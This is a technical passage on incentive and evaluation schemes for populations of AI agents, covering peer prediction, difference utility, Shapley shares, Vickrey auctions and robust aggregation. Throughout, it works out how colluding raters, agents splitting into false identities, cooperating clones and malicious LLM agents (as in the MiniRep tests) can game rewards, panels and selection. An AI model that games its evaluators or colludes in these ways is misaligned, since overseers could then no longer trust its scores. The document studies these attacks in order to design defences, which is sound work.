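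The result is stronger when judging quality takes effort and judging length does not, because raters are then better off reporting on length even if both patterns are identical. Colluders can also easily find a balanced feature. For example, they can hash the item's description and answer according to whether the result is odd or even.

A single mutant that grades by length has no partners and earns nothing, so collusion needs some other way to start. It might start because raters built on the same language model all tend to favour long answers. Clustering also helps colluders, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. In the example, a rare group can grow if each member has more than a 36% chance of being paired with another member.

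A designer who knows the agents' family tree can prevent collusion between related raters by pairing only raters from different lineages. A rating rule that exists in only one lineage then earns nothing. This defence fails if several lineages inherited the same tendency from a common base model.

### When raters share errors

The honest score of 0.18 holds only if raters make independent errors, but clones tend to make the same ones. Two honest clones that give identical answers score 0.5 with each other, as much as two colluders, even though each is right only 80% of the time.

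This can prevent a better rater from spreading. Suppose a new rater that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, joins a population of such clones. It agrees with a clone on 77% of items and earns 0.77 − 0.5 = 0.27, while the clones earn 0.5 from one another, so selection removes the better rater.

If the raters' errors were independent, the older raters would earn 0.18 and the newcomer 0.27, so the newcomer would spread instead. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove more generally that a more accurate rater earns more on average when the two answers are equally common, raters' errors are independent, and the rater's peers do better than chance.

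Sparta's judges all had the same base model, so they probably shared some errors. Pairing raters from different lineages would help only if the lineages had diverged enough to make different errors.

### What happens when populations learn

Equilibrium analysis shows which outcomes can last but not which ones a population will reach. Shnayder and colleagues used replicator dynamics to find out. They used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to estimate how graders' impressions varied with the quality of the work on each of 104 questions. They then simulated populations that mixed honest grading with other strategies, such as always giving the same grade, grading too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades. For each question and payment scheme, they started from 100 random mixtures and recorded how often the population became honest.

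Output agreement, which pays raters when their answers match, did badly. In one example with two possible answers, populations that started with at least half their raters honest could end up with everyone giving the same answer. Honest raters in that example agree 75% of the time, and raters who always give the more common answer do better than honest ones once they make up more than about 31% of the population.

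Correlated agreement was among the most reliable schemes. In one example, the population became honest even though few raters started that way. Another scheme compares a rater's agreement with its immediate peers to its agreement with the whole population. It did as well in theory, but it needed many raters per item and was less reliable with three. A third scheme rewarded near-agreement and gave nothing for unanimity, but populations still drifted towards almost everyone giving the same answer.

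These results favour correlated agreement partly because of how the researchers set up the test. When merging grades paid as much as honesty, they added a tiny penalty for merging so that honesty would win. They also estimated graders' impressions from the grades students submitted, which may not have been honest. More importantly, none of the strategies used an irrelevant feature. The simulations show that correlated agreement resists constant answers, but they do not test the attack that succeeds above 26% in the worked example.

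Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two raters who learn from their own payments over many rounds. They first considered raters with no regret, meaning that in the long run neither would have earned noticeably more on average by sticking to a single strategy. This common standard for good learning does not ensure honesty, because under any scheme that bases payments on a fixed number of recent rounds, two raters can follow a sequence of reports that ignores the items and still have no regret.

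Honesty emerges under correlated agreement for a family of learners that choose strategies according to their accumulated payoffs. In each round, a rater that always answers "good" earns 1 if its peer answers "good" in that round and loses 1 if the peer answered "good" in the previous round. These payments cancel out over time, so the rater's total stays between −1 and 1 however many rounds are played. The total payoff from honesty keeps growing once both raters lean towards it.

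Convergence also requires that a rater's chance of trying other strategies falls quickly enough as one strategy pulls ahead. Feng and colleagues added this condition in a revised version after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the original theorem. Without the condition, the proof shows that each rater's probability of choosing the winning strategy approaches 1, but not that raters eventually stop choosing other strategies.

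The definition of convergence to honesty includes the case in which both raters always report the opposite of what they see. The theorem covers only two possible answers and four strategies: honest reporting, reversal and the two constant answers. If both raters answered by length, a strategy the theorem leaves out, they would earn 0.5 per round in the example, and their payments would not cancel out.

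Experiments with people have given mixed results. In 2014, Xi Alice Gao and three colleagues tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. According to Kong and colleagues, participants were honest more often when their pay was flat than when it depended on their peers' answers. But honest reporting took little effort, so it hardly needed a reward, and nobody told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. Another experiment that year found that simple payments could encourage effort and that workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that coordination may have been harder there because workers had many possible answers.

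### How rating standards can drift

Most of this theory assumes that a rater's impression is no more detailed than its report, so a rater asked to choose between "good" and "bad" sees the work only as good or bad. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied raters who form more detailed impressions. They modelled each impression as a number, and a rater reports "good" if that number is above some pass mark.

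In the main example, each rater's impression is the sum of the work's quality and a personal error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the designer sets a pass mark of 0.1 and pays by output agreement. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should answer "good". But the work is probably a little closer to average than it appears, so the rater expects its peer to answer "good" about 48% of the time and earns more by answering "bad".

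If raters near the pass mark act on this, the effective pass mark rises to perhaps 0.13, and raters just above the new mark then have the same incentive. The mark keeps rising until everyone answers "bad". Similarly, a pass mark below 0 falls until everyone answers "good". Only a pass mark of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and any small disturbance starts the rise or fall.

Correlated agreement prevents this runaway drift but may not preserve the designer's standard. With a pass mark of 0.1, a rater with an impression of 0.09 expects its peer to answer "good" 48.2% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an average piece of work. Correlated agreement rewards an answer that peers give more often for this piece than for an average one, so the rater expects to earn more by answering "good" even though the work falls short of the pass mark. The effective mark therefore drifts back to 0. Frongillo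 and colleagues show that in many cases only one pass mark is usable, and that it depends on the distribution of raters' impressions, not on the designer's choice.

A designer who wants to reward only excellent work could therefore end up rewarding everything above average. The paper proposes asking raters for a finer judgement, such as low, medium or high, and then converting it to two categories. With suitable settings, this gives the designer a larger choice of stable pass marks in the paper's main example.

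### What an adversarial share does to honest raters

Liu and Wei asked how many adversaries correlated agreement can tolerate. They studied federated learning, in which participants train models on their own data and share the models instead of the data. The designer pays for each model based on how its predictions on unlabelled items compare with those of a randomly chosen peer.

Suppose there are two possible labels and a fraction γ of participants submit adversarial models. Let α and β be the honest models' error rates on the two labels, and α* and β* the error rates of the best possible model. Liu and Wei proved that truthful reporting remains the best strategy if

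(1 − γ)/γ > (1 − α* − β*)/(1 − α − β).

If honest models are wrong 20% of the time on each label and the best possible model 5% of the time, the right side is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so γ must be below 40%. If honest models are as good as the best possible model, the limit on γ rises to 50%.

The condition follows from the worst case, in which adversaries take the best possible model and reverse its answers. A peer's value as a reference is proportional to 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, which is 0.6 for an honest model and −0.9 for the reversed one. If a fraction γ of peers are adversarial, the average value is 0.6(1 − γ) − 0.9γ. Better reports earn more as long as this average is positive. At γ = 30%, it has fallen from 0.6 to 0.15, so honest participants still do best by telling the truth but earn only a quarter as much for it.

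We can use Liu and Wei's condition to check whether an honest participant should keep reporting truthfully, but we need the invasion threshold to check whether the adversaries earn more than honest participants and will therefore spread.

When labels are balanced and errors are independent, adversaries who reverse the best model's answers start to earn more than honest participants at 40%, which happens to match the other limit. If the adversaries are clones that make identical errors, they earn more from one another, so they out-earn honest participants above about 37%.

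The two limits differ when raters collude on an irrelevant feature. Colluders who answer by length are wrong half the time on each label, so their value as a reference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. By Liu and Wei's calculation, they reduce the payments but never make truthful reporting unprofitable, however many there are. Yet when colluders make up 30% of the population, an honest rater earns 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.126 and would earn 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 by joining them. The proof doesn't cover this option because it assumes that two participants' reports are independent once the true label is known, and the reports of two raters who both answer by length are not.

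Liu and Wei also tested their scheme with an adversarial share of 0.3 on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They trained a weaker and a stronger model and gradually increased the share of predictions that each misreported. On the digits, misreporting lowered the score, as intended. On the photographs, where the weaker model was right only 62% of the time and the stronger 77%, the score fell less steadily.

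The test was milder than a population with 30% adversaries would be. The researchers averaged the peer's predictions for the original image (weight 0.7) and for a version altered to mislead it (weight 0.3), then used the most likely label as the reference. The attack could not change that label if the peer was more than about 71% confident in its original prediction. In a real population, the randomly chosen peer would be an adversary 30% of the time, however confident the honest models were.

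Other schemes address adversaries directly. Feng and colleagues cite one by Schoenebeck and others that tolerates a small fraction of adversarial raters.

### Are the payments accurate enough to serve as fitness?

A scheme can make honesty the best strategy on average and still be a poor way to choose which raters to copy, because scores on single items are noisy. In the balanced example, an honest rater's score on one item has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Over 100 items, the standard error of the mean falls to about 0.07, which is usually small enough to distinguish an honest rater from one that always gives the same answer.

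Good raters are much harder to distinguish from slightly better ones. When paired with peers who are right 80% of the time, a rater that is right 85% of the time earns 0.21, while one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.18. Each rater would have to judge roughly 4,000 items before this difference reached two standard errors. Averaging the subtracted term over many pairs of items would reduce that number to about 1,900.

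Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, examined the related question of whether raters' payments end up being fair. They tested peer prediction schemes for peer assessment on simulated raters and on real data. Most schemes did poorly as originally proposed, and a scheme's theoretical resistance to strategic reporting only roughly predicted its performance in the experiments. In some cases, combining a scheme with a realistic statistical model of the raters improved both its fairness and its resistance to strategic reporting.

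### Adding a few trusted answers

Gao and colleagues found that when the designer can audit some of the ratings, using peer prediction for the rest can be worse than paying a flat rate for them.

Suppose a trusted evaluator is right 90% of the time, and the designer scores audited ratings by correlated agreement with that evaluator. An honest rater earns 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 for an audited rating, and a colluder who answers by length earns 0. If honest judgement costs 0.05 per item and unaudited ratings receive flat pay, honesty is worthwhile when the designer audits more than about 21% of ratings (0.05/0.24). If unaudited ratings are instead paid by correlated agreement among peers, the designer must audit about 66% before universal honesty pays more than universal collusion.

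Gao and colleagues proved that, under natural conditions, flat pay never requires more audits than any of the existing peer prediction schemes they considered. Peer prediction still rewards raters for coordinating on unaudited ratings, so the audits have to outweigh that reward. With flat pay, a rater's earnings don't depend on what other raters do, so colluders gain nothing from becoming more common. The researchers had already used such a system for peer grading in a large university class over three years, and report it worked well.

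## Can utility functions be designed so that gaming them does not pay?

Peer prediction tries to reward honest reports. A designer can also look for a utility function that an agent can raise only by raising the system objective, G. Such a function would stop agents from gaining at the expense of G, but it would not repair a flaw in G.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for such a utility. It must be aligned with G, which they call "factored", meaning that when one agent changes its behaviour and the others don't, that agent's utility rises exactly when G rises. It must also be learnable, meaning that the agent's own actions affect its utility strongly compared with everyone else's actions.

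Rewarding every agent with the global utility G aligns its incentives perfectly with G but makes learning hard. If G is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, which vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent's own behaviour accounts for only about 1% of the variance in its reward.

Difference utility does better on learnability without giving up alignment. It pays agent *i*

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(without agent *i*).

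The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so if the agent changes its behaviour and G rises from 10 to 12, Dᵢ also rises by 2. Subtracting it also removes much of the variation that other agents cause. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that alignment and unlimited learnability for every agent are in general incompatible, so a designer can reduce this variation but not always eliminate it.

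*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) calls this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed. To calculate it, the designer deletes the agent's actions from the record and recomputes G, without rerunning the system. But the paper's proof of alignment requires deleting everything the agent influenced, including other agents' later reactions. For language models that read one another's messages, that could be most of the record.

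### An experiment with 168 agents

Wolpert and colleagues tested difference utility on a crowding problem. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and G was the total over all seven nights. The researchers compared three utilities: G, an equal share of the worth of the agent's chosen night, and difference utility.

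After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, agents with difference utility had found the best arrangement, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 agents on the seventh, for a total of 13.05. Agents rewarded with G reached 6.01, and agents rewarded with equal shares spread evenly over the week and reached 3.25.

The gap follows from the formulas. A seventh visitor lowers a night's worth from 2.21 to 2.18, so its difference utility is −0.03. It does better on the crowded night, where its effect is almost zero. Under equal shares, it would receive 0.31 on the seven-visitor night and almost nothing on the crowded night. Agents rewarded with equal shares therefore keep moving to the quieter nights until every night is too full.

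Agents rewarded with G eventually found the best arrangement, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference utility. When only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference-utility agents. These are averages over 50 runs of a problem in which agents hardly affect one another except through crowding.

The agents in this experiment learned individually, so the result may not hold under selection. Alignment concerns one agent changing its own behaviour, whereas selection compares agents with one another. In the best arrangement, each of the 36 agents on the quiet nights has a difference utility of 0.03, and the other 132 have almost none. If selection replaced one of the 132 with a copy of one of the 36, a quiet night would get a seventh visitor and G would fall.

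Copying can also reduce a good agent's score to 0. Suppose an agent does a job worth 1, and selection makes a copy that does the same job. Removing either one now changes nothing, so both score 0. An attacker could eliminate a rival by registering a copy of it.

### Splitting one agent into two

Alignment covers changes by one agent at a time, and Wolpert and colleagues say that it does not cover several agents changing at once. Agents that use false identities exploit this gap.

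Suppose a participant's agent delivers a value of 1 on its own and earns 1 − 0 = 1. The participant then splits the work between two identities so that both are needed. Removing either one would reduce the value to 0, so each identity earns 1 and the participant earns 2 in total. With ten such identities, the participant would earn 10, although the system would still receive a value of 1.

Groups can also gain by doing worse work. Suppose two agents can each complete a task worth 1. If both do so, either one is dispensable, so each earns 0. If each instead does half of the task and the halves fit together badly, the result might be worth only 0.6, but both agents are now needed, so each earns 0.6. Their combined utility rises from 0 to 1.2 while G falls from 1 to 0.6.

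Independent agents would find this agreement hard to keep, because either could raise its own utility from 0.6 to 1 by completing the whole task. A single participant controlling both agents has no reason to break it, since its total utility would fall from 1.2 to 1.

### Shapley shares

Shapley shares, from cooperative game theory, always add up to exactly the value the team produces, whereas difference utilities can add up to more. An agent's Shapley share is the value it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

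This solves the simplest case of splitting. If an agent that delivers a value of 1 splits into two identities that are both needed, whichever arrives second adds the whole value. Averaged over both orders, each identity gets 1/2, so the total stays at 1.

Splitting benefits an agent again once another agent is involved. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two providers of training data, A and B, whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each gets 1/2. If A splits into two identities and all three identities are needed, each gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3.

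More generally, if n agents are all needed and one of them splits into k identities, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). One of ten agents could raise its share from 10% to 53% by splitting into ten. The example with A and B is enough to prove Burnat and Davidson's conclusion that no rule can both give observed identities their exact Shapley shares and make splitting unprofitable in every case.

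*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games (2014)* shows that splitting can also backfire. Two players have five votes each, and a proposal needs six, so each has a share of 1/2. If one splits into five identities with one vote each, the other player needs only one of them to pass a proposal, and the splitter's combined share falls to 1/6. A player gains from splitting when all of its identities are needed, but loses when they can replace one another.

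Limiting what an agent can split among its identities also helps. In a class of voting games with a few large players, a player that splits has to divide a fixed number of votes among its identities. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games (2021)* proves that splitting in these games cannot raise the large players' combined Shapley share above twice their share of the votes.

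Another option is the Banzhaf value, which averages the value an agent adds over all possible teams of the others, counting each team equally. In the example with A and B, A gets 1/2 before the split and 1/4 + 1/4 afterwards, so it gains nothing. But the three shares add up to only 3/4. Scaling them to sum to 1 would give each identity 1/3, so A would get 2/3 in total and again gain from splitting.

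| Rule | One agent that delivers 1 alone, before and after splitting in two | A's total when A and B are both needed, before and after | Values of G needed for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference utility | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 21 |
| Shapley share | 1 to 1 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1,048,576 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 to 1 | 1/2 to 1/2 | 1,048,576 |

A registration fee can also deter splitting. In Burnat and Davidson's example, A's second identity raises its share by 1/6, the third by 1/12 and the fourth by 1/20. A fee of more than 1/6 per extra identity would make splitting unprofitable, but it would burden honest newcomers.

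### Grouping identities before paying them

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping contributions that appear to come from the same source and calculating Shapley shares for the groups. On synthetic classification tasks, providers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under extra identities earned 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley shares and 0.96 times under grouped shares.

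The method works less well when the identities hold different data, so that nothing looks copied. Detecting this kind of split requires other evidence, such as links between accounts. The same problem would arise with agents, because two identities that each do half of a job look like two honest specialists. Mistakenly grouping honest specialists would change what they earn.

### The cost of Shapley shares and their use with language models

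Computing exact Shapley shares for n agents requires the value of all 2ⁿ possible teams. With 20 agents, testing every team would take about two years at one minute per test. The shares can instead be estimated by sampling random orders in which the agents join the team. For 20 agents, 1,000 orders require about 20,000 tests and give a standard error of at most 0.016 if contributions are between 0 and 1.

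Shapley shares also do not guarantee alignment between an agent's reward and the system's output. Suppose agent 1 can work as a generalist, producing 4 with or without agent 2, or as a specialist, producing nothing alone but 5 together with agent 2. Agent 2 produces nothing alone. Agent 1's Shapley share is 4 as a generalist and (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 as a specialist, so it does better as a generalist even though the system would produce more if it specialised. Difference utility would give it 4 as a generalist and 5 as a specialist, so it would do better by specialising.

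Several recent methods use Shapley shares to assign credit among language-model agents. *Shapley-Coop (2025)* redistributes rewards among self-interested agents according to their shares, but notes that the shares are hard to measure directly in long tasks, where an agent often cannot see the eventual effect of its work. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame? (2025)* turns the shares into training signals. It warns against treating every step after an error as invalid, because that would penalise an agent that repairs another agent's mistake. *Who Deserves the Reward? (2026)* combines a Shapley-based reward for each agent with a shared reward for the team's accuracy and a reward for using tools well.

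These methods address the difficulty of learning from a shared reward. Even if a system gave each agent its exact Shapley share, participants who could register more agents could still exploit it by splitting one agent into several.

### The bucket brigade and its parasites

Wolpert and Tumer argued that a designer who chooses the agents' utilities does not need auctions or other mechanisms for eliciting honesty. Their argument assumes that agents pursue the utilities they are given, an assumption that may fail when outsiders supply the agents or when selection can change what they pursue. In an older line of research, agents assign credit by paying one another.

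*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a system of simple rules that act when certain conditions hold. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and later receives bids from the rules it triggers. External rewards go to the rules at the end of a chain and, over many repetitions, reach the earlier rules that made them possible.

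Holland considered a rule that "parasitizes" another by sending it the right message without doing the preparatory work. Suppose the parasite gives up 4 units of strength to act, and would receive 10 from the other rule if that rule acted. Without the preparation, the other rule often can't act, so the parasite loses its 4 units. Holland argued that the parasite would eventually become too weak to compete.

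He set aside the case in which the parasite acts at the same time as the rule that does the preparation. In the simplest version of his system, the two would split the payment equally. If the payment is 10 and each rule pays 4 to act, each receives 5 and gains 1, while the useful rule alone would have gained 6. With two parasites, each of the three rules receives 3.33 and loses money, so the parasites could bankrupt the rule they depend on.

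### Property rights in the Hayek machine

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blamed such failures on unclear ownership. In Holland's system, every rule active when a reward arrives gets a share, so a rule can profit by being active then even if it does harm.

The Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, sells the whole task to one agent at a time. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells to the next bidder. Wealth serves as fitness, because agents that grow rich enough create mutated copies and supply the copies' starting wealth, while the machine removes agents whose wealth falls below their initial capital.

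The design follows three principles: everything belongs to some agent, all trades are voluntary, and trades never create or destroy money. If the other agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside. This is an economic argument, not a proof that the agents will learn to bid well.

Conservation of money also defeats the identity-splitting attack. If one agent pays 0.2 for a task and earns 1, its profit is 0.8. If two identities do the work in sequence, the second pays the first, but this payment cancels out within the pair, so their total profit is still 0.8.

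Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on puzzles that require stacking coloured blocks to match a target. It solved almost all random puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed at most eight. When the researchers changed the rules so that trades could create money, the agents learned to exploit this instead of solving puzzles. When they chose winning bidders at random, with probability proportional to the bid, the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. These experiments support the principles, but the agents began as random programs and none was designed to attack the economy.

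The rules still leave room for underbidding. If only one agent can finish a task worth 10, it might bid 1 and keep 9, leaving the agent that prepared the task unable to cover its own costs. The Hayek machine relies on competitors to push such bids up.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) describes a similar economy of language-model agents that differ only in their prompts. On mathematics problems, the best run raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the 51.9% reported for the same model working alone. But the average after training was 43.9%, so a typical run did not beat the single model.

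The agents do not choose their bids. Each new agent receives a fixed bid slightly above the highest competing one, which guarantees that it acts at least once. This prevents strategic bidding, but an attacker who could keep adding new agents would keep winning auctions.

### How a Vickrey auction rewards truthful bids

When agents choose their bids, the payment rule determines whether they should bid truthfully. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

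Suppose A and B bid for a task worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and the winner pays the loser's bid. If both bid truthfully, A wins, pays 6 and gains 4. Bidding 8 or 20 would not change what A pays, and bidding 5 would lose the auction. If B bid 12 to win, it would pay 10 for something worth 6 and lose 4. Neither bidder can do better than by bidding its true value, whatever the other bids. If winners paid their own bids instead, A would want to bid just above 6, and its bid would no longer show what the task was worth to it.

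### The cloned Vickrey society

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) combines Vickrey auctions with the Hayek machine's chain of sales. At each step, agents bid for the right to act, and the winner later receives any reward plus the next winner's bid. An agent's true value for acting is the system's expected total reward if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards.

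A chain of Vickrey auctions can create money. If the two highest bids are 10 and 6, the previous winner receives 10 but the new winner pays only 6. The new winner could bid 100 without paying more, which would make the earlier step look far too valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

One solution is to give every agent a clone that can do the same thing. The agent and its clone have the same true value, so if they bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal and trades create no money.

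Truthful bidding is then provably a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly eliminating strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

Other equilibria can still exist. Chang and colleagues describe two agents with true values of 1 and 2 that bid 100 and 0. The agent with the lower value wins and pays nothing, and the other would have to pay 100 to win. They expect competition from clones to help agents avoid such outcomes during learning. But if all the clones also bid 0, none could profit by outbidding 100, so cloning does not rule out the bad equilibrium.

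The experiments tested whether learning agents would find a good solution. In a single-step task with true values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, agents with clones bid closest to those values. In a task that required moving right along a chain to reach a reward, societies without clones failed to learn the best strategy.

Clones did not prevent every bubble. The agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so even identical clones often bid different amounts. When the previous winner received the highest bid, agents with clones still overbid for moving left. The best results came from paying the previous winner the second-highest bid, so that trades conserved money even when the clones' bids differed.

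### When the clones collude

The proof covers deviations by one agent, and the learning agents each maximised their own payoff. Neither addresses clones that cooperate.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to each of two clones and 4 to their best rival. If both clones bid truthfully, the winner pays 10 and gains nothing. If one clone bids 0, the other wins at a price of 4 and gains 6. The clone that bid 0 gives up nothing, because it would have had to pay 10 to win, so it has no reason to break the agreement later.

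In the version that pays the previous winner the highest bid, a third partner can make the attack much worse. If the partner acts first and a clone then bids 100, the partner receives 100 but the clone pays only 4, so the group gains 96 units of money that no one paid.

Paying the second-highest bid closes this loophole but not the original one. The previous agent now receives 4 instead of 10. If it could earn 6 by another route, the system takes that route and loses the better outcome. Colluders could avoid losing the sale by keeping the price just above 6.

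Selection could produce this collusion without any agreement between agents. A mutation that makes an agent bid 0 against its relatives would raise its lineage's wealth, while lineages whose members compete would earn nothing from their auctions.

One honest clone from outside the group would restore the price of 10. But it would gain nothing from its bids, so even a small recurring charge, such as the rent in Qi and colleagues' economy, would eventually bankrupt it. A designer who relies on honest clones would therefore have to protect them from selection.

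## How large an adversarial share can the defences withstand?

Most of the defences described so far fail once attackers control enough of a population. Their limits range from a few percent to one half, but these figures measure different things and refer to different kinds of failure.

### What a threshold counts

A limit on the adversarial share γ can refer to agents, identities, stake or reputation. Suppose an attacker controls 40 of a network's 100 identities and holds 10% of its stake and 55% of its reputation. A majority vote would withstand this attacker if votes were counted by identity or weighted by stake, but the attacker would control a vote weighted by reputation. A rule that tolerates adversarial control of only a third of identities would also fail.

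The figure of one third usually comes from protocols that let computers agree on a shared record when some of them send conflicting messages. A common design uses 3f + 1 validators and tolerates up to f dishonest ones. Each decision needs 2f + 1 votes. Any two decisions therefore share at least f + 1 voters, at least one of whom is honest and won't support contradictory records. This guarantees agreement on which ratings the network received, but not that the raters were honest.

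The thresholds in earlier sections also correspond to different events. In BitTensor, colluders' holdings grow when their share of stake exceeds 50%. In the peer prediction examples, above 26% colluders earn more than honest raters, and at 40% truthful reporting stops being an honest participant's best strategy. Comparing these numbers directly would not show which scheme is more robust.

### Breakdown points

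The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the adversarial share at which attackers can push its result to any value. For the mean it is effectively zero. If nine honest ratings average 6 and one attacker reports 1,000, the mean is 105.4.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. If it discards 10% at each end, its breakdown point is 10%, because with ten ratings it removes only one from each end, and a second extreme rating at the same end would remain in the average. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, because the middle rating can't lie outside the range of honest ratings as long as honest raters are a majority.

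But attackers can do harm well below the breakdown point. If a share γ of raters always report high, they fill the top of the list, and the median moves to the honest rating at percentile

0.5 / (1 − γ).

With 30% attackers, this is the 71st percentile.

The table shows how much attackers can add to a rating on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and attackers always give 10.

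| Adversarial share of raters | Mean | Trimmed mean (20% at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.50 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| 20% | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| 30% | +1.50 | +1.23 | +0.57 |
| 40% | +2.00 | +2.03 | +0.97 |

A fixed rating scale limits how far attackers can shift the mean. The trimmed mean does much better than the mean until the share of attackers exceeds its 20% limit. At 40%, it does slightly worse than the mean because it removes only half of the attackers' high ratings and also discards honest low ratings.

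These shifts matter when selection depends on rank. Suppose one agent has an honest median of 7.0 and a colluder has 6.6. With 30% of raters colluding, the colluder's median rises to about 7.2, and the colluder is selected ahead of the better agent. If the colluders also give the better agent 0, they can overturn a lead of up to 1.1 points in the honest medians.

### Random panels

Asking every rater about every agent takes a lot of resources, so a designer may use small random panels instead. A panel can have a colluding majority even when colluders are a minority of the population.

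| Adversarial share | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 15.4% |

The chance that colluders control at least one panel grows over the generations. If a designer draws one panel per generation at a 30% adversarial share, that chance reaches 97% within 20 generations for panels of five and 64% for panels of 15. If each of 20 agents gets its own panel every generation, colluders would control about 65 of the 400 panels of five, or about 20 of the 400 panels of 15. Keeping the chance that they control any of the 400 below 5% would take 77 raters per panel.

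These figures are for a large population. In a population of 20 with six colluders, a panel of 15 can't have a colluding majority, because that would take eight.

### When honest raters make mistakes

Colluders can swing a panel's verdict without holding a majority if honest raters sometimes vote wrongly too. Suppose a panel decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, honest raters are right 80% of the time with independent errors, and colluders always vote for the wrong answer. If panels are drawn at random from a pool with 30% colluders, each member votes wrongly with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A panel of 15 then reaches the wrong verdict 32% of the time, although colluders hold a majority on only 5% of panels.

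Enlarging the panel helps only if a random member is more likely to be right than wrong. If honest raters have accuracy *a*, this requires

γ < 1 − 1/(2a).

The limit is 44% when honest raters are right 90% of the time, 37.5% at 80% and only 17% at 60%.

Honest agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. At the extreme, they would all be wrong together on 20% of cases. A panel of 15 would then be wrong 24% of the time, less often than if errors were independent. But enlarging the panel could never bring its error rate below 20%, whereas a panel of 101 with independent errors would be wrong about 11% of the time. An attacker who learned which cases the model gets wrong could submit only those, and would need no accomplices on the panel.

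### How the adversarial share grows

Under the replicator rule, attackers with any constant fitness advantage eventually exceed the share a defence can withstand, even if they start below it. A higher threshold only delays this. Attackers who leave 5% more copies than honest agents grow from one third of the population to one half in about 14 generations.

The bias in a median can give colluders the advantage. Suppose agents rate one another, and selection keeps those whose median rating exceeds a threshold that 20% of honest agents exceed. Colluders are as good as honest agents and rate outsiders honestly, but always give one another 10. Honest raters disagree as in the table above, and true quality varies between agents by the same amount.

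When colluders make up 30% of the population, the extra 0.57 points let 39% of them pass the selection threshold. They therefore leave almost twice as many copies per agent as honest agents do, and their share rises to 46% in the next generation and 75% in the one after. Colluders that start at 5% have an advantage of only about 10% at first, but it grows with their share, and they reach half the population in about 12 generations. The median's 50% breakdown point therefore protects this population only temporarily, even when colluders start far below it.

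Attackers can also gain influence without producing more copies of themselves. Lin and colleagues point out that a single compromised agent can spread malicious knowledge through whatever the agents share.

### Tests of MiniRep

Experiments that mix honest and malicious language-model agents have mostly kept the adversarial share fixed. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several agents' answers to the same question, scoring each answer before counting the votes. One part of the score measures agreement with other answers, treating agents built on the same model as a single source. Another comes from a small language model trained to judge whether an answer is correct, and a separate model checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep combines these results with each agent's record, limits the total weight of agents that share a model, and takes a weighted vote among seven of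 the ten agents.

The researchers made three of the ten agents malicious and tried seven attacks. In three of the attacks, the attackers coordinated by all giving the same random wrong answer, searching for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage, or supporting one wrong conclusion with different answers. Two attacks began only after the attackers had built up good records. In the last two, an attacker made a small change to an honest answer, such as to an arithmetic operation or a boundary value.

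The table gives average accuracy before and during the attacks. The comparison method is the one of seven alternatives with the highest accuracy under attack.

| Task | Equal votes | Best alternative under attack | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% to 43.8% | 55.3% to 54.4% | 66.8% to 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% to 51.8% | 76.5% to 77.9% | 77.8% to 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions | 18.5% to 10.7% | 21.5% to 19.6% | 21.8% to 21.2% |

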